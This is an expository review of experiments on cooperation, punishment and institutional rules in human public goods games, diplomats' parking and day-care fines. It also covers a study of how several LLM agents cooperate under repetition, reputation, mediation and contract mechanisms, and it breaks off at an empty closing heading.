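Without punishment, the group would earn 98 tokens a round, or 294 over three rounds. If D starts contributing, the group also has 294 tokens after three rounds, so it has recovered the cost of punishment, and it gains an extra 18 tokens in every later round. If D retaliates, the group is 57 tokens behind after three rounds and falls another 9 behind each round, even though the punishment has stopped. If the behaviour of the third round continued to the tenth, the group would earn 1,106 tokens with D contributing and 860 with D retaliating, compared with 980 without punishment.

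The real groups differed in a similar way. Bruhin and colleagues found that players earned an average of 25.5 tokens a round in groups with no players of the type that punished contributors. In groups made up entirely of that type, they earned 15, less than the 20 tokens each player started with. However, the researchers classified players by their behaviour in the same rounds that produced these earnings, so the comparison partly reflects the fact that punishment itself reduces earnings.

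Herrmann and colleagues also compared groups that started with similar contributions. Each extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with 1.3 to 2.2 fewer tokens contributed per player in later rounds, depending on whether the analysis adjusted for the city. Each extra point of free-rider punishment was associated with about half a token more.

### Motives other than revenge

In cities where antisocial punishment was later common, players were already contributing less in the first punishment round, before anyone had been punished, so revenge cannot fully explain the differences between cities. These players may have expected less from each other or anticipated how others would use the deduction points.

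Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies*, ran one-round public goods games in the United States, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Turkey. People cooperated more in the first two countries, mainly because they expected more cooperation from others. Willingness to cooperate and use of punishment were similar in all four. Because the game had only one round, players who were punished could not retaliate in a later one, so large differences in punishment may need repeated play to develop.

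Some players may punish simply to end up ahead of others. Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani (2016), in *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, tested this with a two-player stealing game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One player could take 20 cents from the other, who could then pay 10 cents to reduce the first player's money by 30 cents. American players rarely punished partners who had taken nothing. Indian players punished more overall, and punished thieves and non-thieves about equally unless the theft had left them poorer than the thief. Revenge is an unlikely motive for punishing partners who had taken nothing, because they had done no harm and the game was played only once.

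The researchers designed this experiment because two earlier ones had given conflicting results. One had recruited only Americans, and the other both Americans and Indians without separating them. The comparison between countries is less precise than the total of 2,400 players suggests, since only 176 of the players who could punish were in India, compared with 962 in the United States.

People may also punish to enforce conformity, targeting whatever is unusual in their group. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which a computer made either 60% or 40% of partners cooperate. If conformity were the motive, defectors should punish cooperators more when cooperation is rare, but they punished them more when it was common. This fits resentment of people who make others look bad, but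 it makes the punishment of cooperators in cities such as Athens harder to explain, because players there had fewer generous people to resent.

### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues looked for an explanation in the players' societies. They measured norms of civic cooperation with a survey that asked people in each country how justified it is to evade taxes, claim benefits dishonestly or avoid paying fares on public transport. They also used an index of the rule of law, which covers the quality of courts, police and contract enforcement, and how much people trust and follow society's rules.

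Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with weaker civic norms and in those with a weaker rule of law, and each relationship held after adjusting for the other. Players from countries with stronger civic norms also punished free-riders more harshly, but the rule of law had no clear relationship with that punishment.

These results are less certain than they look. The analysis of antisocial punishment includes almost 20,000 decisions and treats each group of four as independent. But civic norms and the rule of law are scored by country, so the comparison is between only 15 countries. The scores also describe the average citizen, while the players were students.

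Other features of a country could explain the pattern equally well. Antisocial punishment was also strongly related to a measure of how individualist or collectivist a society is. In societies where people deal mostly with those they know, players may have been quicker to see strangers as outsiders. The economist Herbert Gintis pointed instead to democracy, because six of the countries with the least antisocial punishment rank highly for civil liberties and press freedom. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* notes that China scores poorly on these measures but had little antisocial punishment. This exception matters a great deal because the comparison covers so few countries.

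The data are good evidence that the punishment rule's effect varies between populations, because every population played both with and without it. They are much weaker evidence about which feature of a society causes the difference, because researchers can't randomly vary the rule of law across countries. It is even less clear that strengthening a country's courts would reduce antisocial punishment.

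### When the game matters more than the country

Punishment can also do harm when players use it only against low contributors. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017), each contributed token returned only 0.2 to each of four players, so every contribution made the group poorer. Players contributed an average of 0.7 units per round without punishment and 3.4 with it. The extra contributions cost each player 10.8 units over the experiment, not counting the cost of the punishment.

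The researchers then showed the instructions to other people and paid them for correctly guessing the most common opinion about each possible contribution. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the best choice for the group. People may have carried over a norm of sharing from situations where it helps and enforced it here, even though it did harm.

Changing the game can also make punishment work in a place where it usually fails. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran experiments in Valencia, Spain, because earlier research had found a lot of antisocial punishment in southern Europe. Punishment again did little to raise contributions in the standard game, but it did raise them in a version where the smallest contribution in the group determined what everyone received from the project.

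Suppose three players contribute all 50 of their units and the fourth contributes nothing. Under the standard rules, the fourth player earns 125 and the others earn 75 each. When the smallest contribution decides the group's return, the fourth player earns 50 and the others earn nothing. The low contributor gains nothing from the others' efforts and would be better off contributing more, provided the others keep contributing.

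In this version, antisocial punishment was rare, low contributors did not retaliate, and punishment raised both contributions and earnings. The students came from the same population in both versions, so their tendency to punish contributors was not fixed. But the new rule also removed much of the dilemma, because matching others' contributions was now in each student's own interest. The rule may therefore help little where people can still profit by free-riding.

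A punishment rule can fail to improve cooperation when punishment is unreliable. *The cost of noise* (2022) describes online experiments in which chance affected the outcome of punishment. Players spent more on punishment, but much of the extra punishment was antisocial, and cooperation did not improve.

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of how the details of a public goods game change the effect of punishment, in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game, including group size, the number of rounds and the cost of punishment. They ran each version with and without the option to punish, keeping everything else the same.

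On average, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but it lowered the group's earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 (nobody contributes) to 1 (everybody contributes everything). In a second set of experiments, with several groups for each version, the effect ranged from a fall of 44% to a rise of 29%. Whether players could talk to each other was the best predictor of the effect. All the players came from the same two recruitment websites, so this variation came from the rules and not from the society.

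### Moving a rule to another population

Anyone copying a punishment rule should measure earnings as well as contributions, and check who is being punished. In Boston, the extra contributions were worth about 5.2 tokens per player per round, which could offset a good deal of punishment. In Muscat, contributions did not rise, so every deduction point was a loss. An operator who moves a sanction from one population of LLM agents to another also risks reducing earnings without raising contributions.

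Herrmann and colleagues argue that peer punishment works better alongside strong courts and police than as a substitute for weak ones, because antisocial punishment was lowest where formal enforcement was strong. The review *Punishment* (2019) describes a consistent result from an analysis of experiments in 18 societies, in which punishment raised cooperation more in wealthier societies and those where people trust each other more. The same analysis found signs that researchers publish successes more often than failures, so the average benefit may be smaller than published results suggest.

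One alternative is to leave punishment to an authority, so that people who have been punished have no reason to take revenge on contributors. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that modern states do this partly because of the damage antisocial punishment does. Bruhin and colleagues add that societies with many antisocial punishers may need formal sanctions, even though these are probably more expensive and less flexible. Such societies may also have their own ways of enforcing cooperation. Otto notes in *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement* that the practices used to enforce it differ greatly between societies.

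Another option is to teach people how to use the rule when passing it on. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had successive groups of ten students play a public goods game in which punishment worked better when more people joined in. In one experiment, each group wrote advice that the researchers read aloud to the next. Over these generations, the groups learned to coordinate their punishment of defectors. The students came from similar backgrounds, so it is unclear whether advice written in Boston would work in Muscat.

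Testing the punishment rule in the new population is safer than relying on expert judgement. When Alsobay and colleagues asked specialists and laypeople to predict the effect of punishment in new versions of the game, statistical models trained on the earlier experiments made more accurate predictions than either group.

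## Do people keep cooperating when the rules around them change?

Comparing Boston with Muscat cannot show whether cooperation comes from people or from their institutions, because the two cities differ in both. Researchers can separate the two by moving the same people from one set of rules to another. If behaviour changes as soon as the rules do, the rules were sustaining it. If it continues, it reflects either a disposition people already had or a habit they learned under the old rules. A habit that carries over is called a spillover. Random assignment helps to identify spillovers, because groups formed by chance should start with similar dispositions.

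### Habits from an earlier game

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) had 96 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas under two regimes in a Harvard laboratory for less than 20 minutes. After each round, a pair either played again or split up and found new partners. In one regime the chance of another round was 7/8, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. In the other it was 1/8, and most games ended after one round. Mutual cooperation paid each player 4 units and mutual defection paid 1 in both regimes, but defecting against a cooperator paid 5 in the long games and 6 in the short ones.

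Suppose a player's partner cooperates until the player defects, and then defects for the rest of the game. Defecting brings an immediate gain of T − R (temptation minus reward), but costs R − P (reward minus punishment) in every later round. If δ is the chance of another round, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating pays when

(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) > T − R

In the long games, a player who defects gains 1 unit and loses 3 × 7 = 21. In the short games, a player who defects gains 2 and loses only 3 × 1/7, or about 0.4. Even a selfish player can therefore do well by cooperating in the long games, but not in the short ones. Players learned this quickly, and they cooperated often in the long games and rarely in the short ones.

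Everyone then played the same set of anonymous games, once each, so that nobody could gain from a partner's later goodwill. In the dictator game, people from the long games gave away 22.7% of their money and people from the short games gave 9.5%. People from the long games also contributed more to a public good. In a trust game, one player can send money, which the experimenter triples, and the other decides how much to return. People from the long games returned 33.7% and people from the short games returned 22.1%.

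Players in the long games earned more from cooperating, so the researchers gave the other players a larger sum at the start. The two groups finished the first stage with similar amounts, which rules out wealth as the explanation.

Alternatively, people from the long games may have been rewarding recipients they assumed to be generous, since the recipients had taken part in the same session. Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the experiment online with 237 Americans and told them the recipients had not played the earlier games. The difference remained, at 27.4% and 16.5%. The researchers conclude that the regime probably changed what people wanted to do, as well as what they expected of others.

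The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole sessions to a regime, and the laboratory version had only six. The experiment also had no group that skipped the first stage, so it is unclear whether the long games made people more generous or the short games made them less so.

Peysakhovich and Rand think people learn rules of thumb from situations they meet often, and apply them in unusual situations unless they stop to think. After the games, players answered three questions whose obvious answers are wrong. The earlier regime affected generosity among the 65 people who made at least one mistake. It had no clear effect among the 31 who made none, though with so few people the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

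In a second experiment with 122 people, players from the long games spent more on punishing selfishness between strangers. They almost never punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. Some players from the short games did, although the evidence for this difference was weak. If the difference is real, living where cooperation is rarely rewarded could help explain the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found in some cities.

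None of this evidence shows how long a habit of cooperation lasts. Peysakhovich and Rand cite two experiments, one by Duffy and Ochs and the other by Fréchette and Yuksel, in which players moved from a repeated game that supported cooperation to one that did not. Cooperation fell sharply at the switch, then declined somewhat further until hardly anyone cooperated. A habit may last longer in daily life, where people return every day to the institution that taught it.

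### Habits from imposed rules

In the long games, players had a reason to cooperate because their partners could retaliate. Courts and inspectors provide an external reason, and some psychologists worry that such incentives replace people's own motives for behaving well. *From good institutions to good norms* (Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand, 2017) tested this with 516 Americans, who played ten rounds of a public goods game online in groups of three. Some groups had no enforcement. In the others, each player had a 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% chance of being inspected in each round, and inspected players lost 1.5 points for every point they had kept.

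Players contributed 46% of their points without inspections and about 83% with them. A 5% chance of inspection worked as well as a 20% chance. Players lost 0.5 or 0.6 points for each point they contributed, depending on the version of the game. The expected fine for keeping a point was 0.3 points at the highest inspection rate and 0.075 at the lowest. A purely selfish player should therefore have contributed nothing in any version.

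The fine must have done more than change the payoffs. *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* (2013) describes a similar result, in which small fines raised cooperation even though free-riding was still more profitable than cooperating. One explanation in the paper is that a fine draws attention to misbehaviour.

The players in Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment then played a dictator game with strangers and no inspections. Those from groups with inspections gave 32.4% of their points, and those from groups without gave 25.3%. An imposed rule can therefore leave a habit of generosity behind, at least for a few minutes. The effect may have been fragile, because the gap was almost 12 percentage points when the dictator game came straight after the public goods game, but less than 3 when a punishment game came in between. The smaller gap could have been due to chance, and the difference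 between the two gaps was also statistically uncertain.

Unlike the long games in *Habits of Virtue*, inspections had no direct effect on players' willingness to punish selfish strangers. Stagnaro and colleagues had expected this, because the inspections gave people practice in contributing but not in punishing. Real institutions showed a similar but much weaker pattern. In two surveys of 707 and 1,705 Americans, people with more confidence in the police and courts gave more in a dictator game, but this confidence explained less than 1% of the variation in giving.

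While a rule is in force, it can also affect behaviour it doesn't cover. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021) had people play two public goods games at once. Requiring a minimum contribution in one game raised contributions in the other, which had no minimum. The requirement did not make players more trusting in a later trust game.

The rule that raises cooperation the most while it is in force may not have the most lasting effect. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, compared punishments and rewards in a public goods game. Fines raised contributions the most while they were in force. After the incentives ended, contributions stayed above the baseline for a while in every version, but held up much better after rewards than after punishments.

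### Diplomats' parking tickets in New York

Laboratory games last minutes and involve small sums. Fisman and Miguel (2007) studied a larger change of rules in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, using the parking records of United Nations diplomats from 149 countries. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity allowed the diplomats to ignore parking fines in New York, and in about five years they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets. The city then gained the power to take away the diplomatic plates of any vehicle with three or more unpaid tickets.

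The table gives unpaid tickets per diplomat per year. The corruption index is based mainly on surveys of experts and investors, and higher scores mean more corruption in the home country.

| Country | Corruption index | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 0.50 | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
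| Benin | 0.76 | 50.4 | 6.50 |
| Italy | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Japan | −1.16 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| Norway | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Before the city began enforcing its parking rules, none of the diplomats had to pay their tickets, yet they behaved very differently. Those from more corrupt countries generally had more unpaid tickets, with exceptions such as Kuwait. They seem to have brought their countries' norms with them. Fisman and Miguel could not rule out that some feared trouble at home, but they found little sign that governments punished anyone for parking tickets.

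Unpaid tickets fell by more than 98% once enforcement began. Some diplomats may have started paying, but total tickets, paid and unpaid, still fell by an estimated 97% or so. Every mission faced the new rule, so there was no comparison group, and some diplomats left or arrived during the study. Still, the fall was so large and sudden that enforcement is by far the most likely cause.

Enforcement had a larger effect than home-country norms. In Fisman and Miguel's estimates, moving from a corruption score like Nigeria's to one like Norway's was associated with about 80% fewer tickets. But norms still mattered after enforcement began, since the link between corruption and tickets stayed about the same in proportional terms. If diplomats from two countries had 50 and 10 tickets each, a 98% cut would leave them with 1 and 0.2. The first group would still have five times as many, but the gap would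 have shrunk from 40 tickets to less than 1. Where the diplomats come from would then matter little for keeping streets clear, but it would still matter for predicting how they would behave if enforcement stopped.

The norms also weakened with time. Diplomats collected more unpaid tickets the longer they stayed in New York, and the proportional increase was fastest among those from less corrupt countries. Nearly all of the increase in this group came before enforcement began. They may have learned from colleagues that ignoring the fines had no consequences. The difference between countries in how fast tickets increased was no longer statistically clear when the researchers compared each diplomat only with their own earlier record.

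### When a fine makes behaviour worse

A penalty can also make people cooperate less. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay with the children when parents arrived late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) for arriving more than ten minutes late, and they removed it 12 weeks later. The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week, calculated from the published figures.

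| | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine in six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four comparison centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had previously thought of the teacher as doing them a favour, which they should not abuse, and that the fine turned the extra time into a service. The service was cheap compared with a babysitter, who earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour in Israel. On this account, parents still saw the extra time as a service when it became free, so they kept using it.

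The parents' behaviour can also be explained without a change in their values. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have feared that a centre would eventually expel their child. They learned from the fine that the worst outcome was a charge of 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini could not tell whether the regime had changed the parents' motives or only what they knew about the regime.

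The same researchers then repeated the study and recorded each family's behaviour (Gneezy and Rustichini 2005, *The Second Day-Care Center Study*). Lateness again increased after the fine began, and this time it rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among the families who had been late most often at the start. The fine therefore seems to have encouraged lateness more among habitual latecomers than among punctual parents.

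Laboratory evidence gives more support to the idea that people treat a fine as a price. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019), people accepted payment for a task and could then leave the work to a partner. A fine payable to the partner had no effect on average, because it made selfish people do more of the work and prosocial people do less. When the fine went to the experimenter, prosocial people did more of the work. Compensating the partner may have felt like buying permission to leave them the work, while paying the experimenter was clearly a penalty.

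The timing of a payment can also matter. *Fee vs Fine* compares two charges of equal value for taking money, a fee paid beforehand and a fine paid afterwards. The fee reduced the total that people took. The fine had no significant overall effect, because some people took more when they faced it and others stopped taking money altogether.

A fine for late parents worked in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris with 32 municipal after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96 in the year after the town introduced the fine. Parents had helped design the scheme, and the town explained that lateness made life difficult for staff. The fine rose with parents' income and the length of the delay, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

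There was no comparison group, and all these features were introduced together, so nobody can say which mattered. Lateness was also much rarer to begin with, at about 0.6% of pick-ups compared with roughly 5% in Haifa. The size of the penalty alone is unlikely to explain why some fines work. The inspections in Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment were too weak to make free-riding unprofitable, yet contributions rose sharply. A small penalty may work when people take it as a sign that an act is wrong rather than as permission to do it.

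### Evidence for a stable cooperative trait

People respond to rules, but they also differ in how cooperative they are. McAuliffe (2018) describes a 2014 study by Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand in which 576 people played a dictator game, a public goods game and both roles in a trust game, all of which let them pay to help others. People who were generous in one game tended to be generous in the rest. The researchers called this general and lasting tendency the "cooperative phenotype". They thought each game also involved motives of its own, so the games were not interchangeable.

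The participants also played games in which they could pay to punish others. Their decisions in these games were related to each other but formed a separate group from their decisions about helping. A person's generosity therefore does little to predict whether they will enforce generosity in others.

*Extending the cooperative phenotype* (2017) looked for the same pattern in more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. People who cooperated more in one game again tended to cooperate more in others and to trust strangers more. All four countries are rich and have fairly strong institutions, so the results may not apply everywhere.

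Benz and Meier (2008) and Franzen and Pointner (2013) found that people who gave more in experiments also tended to be more helpful outside them. This correlation is evidence of a trait, but it can be too weak to predict what any one person will do. A game played once with nobody watching also leaves out many of the reasons people help in daily life.

A trait can be stable even when rules have large effects on behaviour. Suppose three people give 10%, 20% and 30% of their money under one regime and 30%, 40% and 50% under another. Their ranking is unchanged and the correlation between regimes is perfect, but average giving has doubled. The families in the second day-care study behaved somewhat like this. Lateness rose overall, but those who had been late most often remained the most likely to be late. Measuring how much cooperation depends on the rules therefore requires changing the rules,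 because correlations only show who cooperates more than whom.

### Three predictions for AI agents

If LLM agents resemble people, these experiments lead to three predictions that researchers can test with the token game.

| Prediction | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation moves with the rules | Run the same model with and without a fine for each token it keeps | It contributes the same amount in both, although it had room to contribute more or less |
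| One rule has different effects on different populations | Introduce the same fine to several models and measure how much each one changes | All the models change by about the same amount |
| Habits outlast a regime for a time | Remove the fine after ten rounds and compare the agents with others that never faced one | The two groups behave alike from the first round without a fine, or the difference between them never fades |

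The day-care study is a reason to predict that cooperation will change when the rules do, though it may fall instead of rising. A small fine could make an agent contribute less if it treats the fine as a price. Researchers should look at each model separately, because a fine that leads one model to contribute more and another to contribute less could appear to have no effect on average.

A rule should also affect cooperation more while it is in force than through the habit it leaves behind. In Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment, inspections raised contributions by 37 percentage points while they lasted, but raised later giving by only 7 points. The two figures come from different games, so the comparison is rough. In the experiments that kept players in a repeated game after the rules changed, the remaining cooperation soon disappeared.

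### Where the comparison with people may fail

LLM agents differ from people in at least four ways that could make these predictions wrong.

Experience changes people, but a model's weights normally stay fixed after release. If an AI agent that has paid fines keeps cooperating after the fines end, the cause is probably the record of earlier rounds in the text it reads. This habit should vanish as soon as someone deletes the record, whereas a human habit fades gradually. But if a developer trains the model further under a particular set of rules, the habit would be in the weights and might not fade at all when those rules end.

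A diplomat who moves to New York remembers a lifetime at home, but an AI agent that moves to a new marketplace knows about the old one only if its owner has given it a memory of what happened there. Without that memory, it cannot recognise a partner who cheated it or recall that cooperation used to benefit it. This makes spillovers less likely, but easier to study. Researchers can give one copy of an agent a history of fines and another copy no history, then put both in the same game. They cannot do this with people, who never start out identical.

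A thousand copies of a model with the same prompt have essentially one disposition, unlike a thousand students, who each have their own. Running more copies measures that model more precisely but doesn't show how other models would respond to the rule. Copies may also cooperate for a reason that people don't have. If four copies in the token game always make the same choice, then whenever one contributes a token, all four do, and each gets back 1.6 tokens instead of 0.4. An agent that reasons this way could contribute everything when playing with its copies and nothing when playing with strangers.

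The students in Boston and Muscat each brought the norms of one place. A language model has learned from descriptions of many places, and the language or wording of a prompt might determine which norms it follows. The same model could then respond to a punishment rule like a player in Boston under one prompt and like a player in Muscat under another. In that case, the "population" that matters for the second prediction would be a model together with its prompt. The training text probably also includes accounts of these experiments. A model given a version of the day-care study might choose to arrive late after a fine because its training text reports that parents did. Researchers therefore need games whose results are not in that text.

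## How much does the behaviour of the same AI models change when the rules of the game change?

Researchers can test the same AI model under several sets of rules, because clearing its memory between games keeps one game from affecting how it plays the next. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models this way on the same four games, with and without a mechanism, which is a rule change meant to make cooperating benefit the player.

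### Six models and four dilemmas

The six models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that does not. They made more than 50,000 decisions, playing against each other in every combination. The prompts gave the actions neutral labels and never named the games, so that the models would have to work out an answer instead of repeating a known one. At least one model, Gemini, still identified a game as "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma".

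In that game, players got 2 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. In the public goods game, three players each chose whether to keep one point or contribute it, and each contributed point gave all three players 0.5 points.

In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If one seller charges 5, the other can earn 6 by charging 4. Each seller then has the same reason to undercut 4 with 3, and 3 with 2, until both earn only 2.

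In the trust game, an investor and a partner choose at the same time. If the investor invests and the partner shares, each gets 10. If the partner keeps everything instead, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. If the investor doesn't invest, each gets 4, unless the partner shares anyway, in which case the investor gets 6 and the partner gets 2.

When the models played each game once with no mechanism, five of the six defected almost every time. The sixth, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time, but about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

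### How each mechanism makes cooperation pay

Repetition lets players retaliate, which made cooperation pay in Peysakhovich and Rand's long games. With the payoffs of this prisoner's dilemma, and partners who never forgive a defection, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ, the chance of another round, satisfies

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5

Tewolde and colleagues set δ, the chance of another round, at 0.8, which gives four more rounds on average. A defector gains 1 point and can expect to lose 4. The models saw only the last three rounds, but even three rounds of retaliation would lose the defector 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95 points. The same calculation gives a threshold for each of the other games.

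| Game | Points each if all cooperate | Points each if all defect | Points for defecting alone | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Public goods game | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Trust game | 10 | 4 | 20 (partner) | 0.625 |

Under the reputation mechanism, players meet a new partner in each round and see a record of that partner's past games, so cheating one partner can make the next one less willing to cooperate. The study tested a shorter record, which covered only the partner's own recent games, and a longer one, which also covered the games of the partner's earlier partners. The longer record can help a player tell someone who cheated from someone who was punishing a cheat.

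Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. Two players who delegate get 2 points each. A player who defects while the other delegates gets only 1, because the mediator defects too. Delegating never earns a player less than defecting.

Contracts change the payoffs directly by moving points between players. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points.

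| Your choice | The other player's choice | Your points without the contract | Your points with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

Under the contract, cooperating earns 1 point more than defecting whatever the other player does, and the contract adds no points to the game. In the experiment, each model proposed a contract or a mediator, and the players voted on the proposals. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

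### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem about equilibria that covers all four families. An equilibrium is a situation in which no player can gain by changing only their own choices. In the unmodified dilemmas, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. They show that if every player would prefer some other outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism makes that outcome an equilibrium too. Repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of another round, and the full result for reputation also needs the longer kind of record. When players see only the last few rounds, as in the experiment, a weaker version of the theorem applies.

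Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. A player who expects the others to ignore the mediator, reject the contract and defect regardless gains nothing by acting differently. The theorem shows that self-interested players can sustain cooperation under these rules, but it doesn't show whether a particular group of models will.

### How much cooperation each rule produced

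The table shows how much of the attainable gain the models achieved. 0% means they earned no more than if everyone had defected, and 100% means they earned as much as if everyone had cooperated. The figures for individual games are calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues published.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
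| No mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, longer record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, shorter record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

The same six models behaved very differently under different rules, and the ranking of the rules partly depended on the game. Repetition ranked first in the trust game but did much worse than contracts in the public goods game. In the trust game, the two players' combined points depend only on whether the investor invests, so the score of 89% shows that investors usually did, but it doesn't measure whether their partners shared.

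The strength of the incentive does not explain these results. Repetition achieved 77% of the gain in the prisoner's dilemma but 33% in the public goods game, although both have a threshold of 0.5. It achieved 36% in the traveller's dilemma, where the threshold is only 0.25. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the latter two games, when they had nothing to retaliate against.

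Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ between 0.7 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma. This made little difference under repetition, which is consistent with the theory because all these values are well above 0.5. Under reputation, cooperation tended to be higher when another round was less likely, even though players then had less to gain from a good record. The models clearly responded to the mechanism, but not as a calculating player would.

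Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a later account of the project, suggests one possible explanation, which is that some mechanisms are easier to understand. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent must interpret a long history and guess what a stranger is like from it, and here the longer record seems to have done more harm than good.

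Different models also did best under different rules. The next table shows how much each model earned, on the same scale. A model can earn less than 0% when others exploit it and more than 100% when a contract pays it, so earnings don't measure how often it cooperated.

| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 62% | 86% | 56% |
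| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 9% | 63% | 87% | 106% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 13% | 65% | 85% | 114% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 59% | 76% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | −13% | 50% | 24% | 45% |
| Qwen3-30B | 9% | 54% | 58% | 78% |

Five models earned more under mediation than under repetition, while GPT-4o earned about half as much. It often failed to delegate to the mediator, and sometimes recognised the best action but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Claude earned less under contracts than under mediation, apparently because it was sometimes too generous to models that then defected.

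The models also wrote part of the institution themselves by proposing contracts. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. In the trust game, Claude's proposals succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, because the other agents tended to vote for it and sign it. A platform that lets agents draft their own contracts may therefore need at least one agent that can draft them well.

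### When successful models spread

People tend to switch to agents that earn them more, so the mix of agents in a population will change over time. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, in which a model's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. All six models began with equal shares, and the simulation ran for 1,000 steps. The models did not learn during the simulation, so only their shares changed.

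Without a mechanism, the share of the attainable gain fell from 7% to 2%, because GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, lost out to the others. With a mechanism, the share rose from 59% to 99% under repetition, and to almost 100% under mediation and contracts. The researchers could not calculate the share for reputation, because players kept changing partners and no pair of models had a fixed payoff.

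A simplified population shows why the direction reverses. In a single prisoner's dilemma, if half the players always cooperate and half always defect, the cooperators average 1 point and the defectors 2, so the cooperators disappear. In the second case, the game repeats with δ = 0.8, and copiers replace the cooperators. Copiers cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's last move. The average payoffs per round, with later rounds weighted by the chance of reaching them, are as follows.

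| | Against a copier | Against a defector | In a population with half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier earns | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Defector earns | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The copiers now earn more and spread, but only if they start with more than a quarter of the population. Below that, they meet too many defectors, and the population moves towards the other equilibrium, in which everyone defects. Tewolde and colleagues started from an even mix of models that already cooperated fairly often under these rules, so their results don't show that a mechanism could get a population of almost all defectors to cooperate.

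The figures near 100% also combine two effects of the rules, which first change how each model behaves and then which models remain. An operator who cannot choose the agents on a platform may still influence which ones remain by deciding which behaviour earns the most.

### An instruction to be selfish

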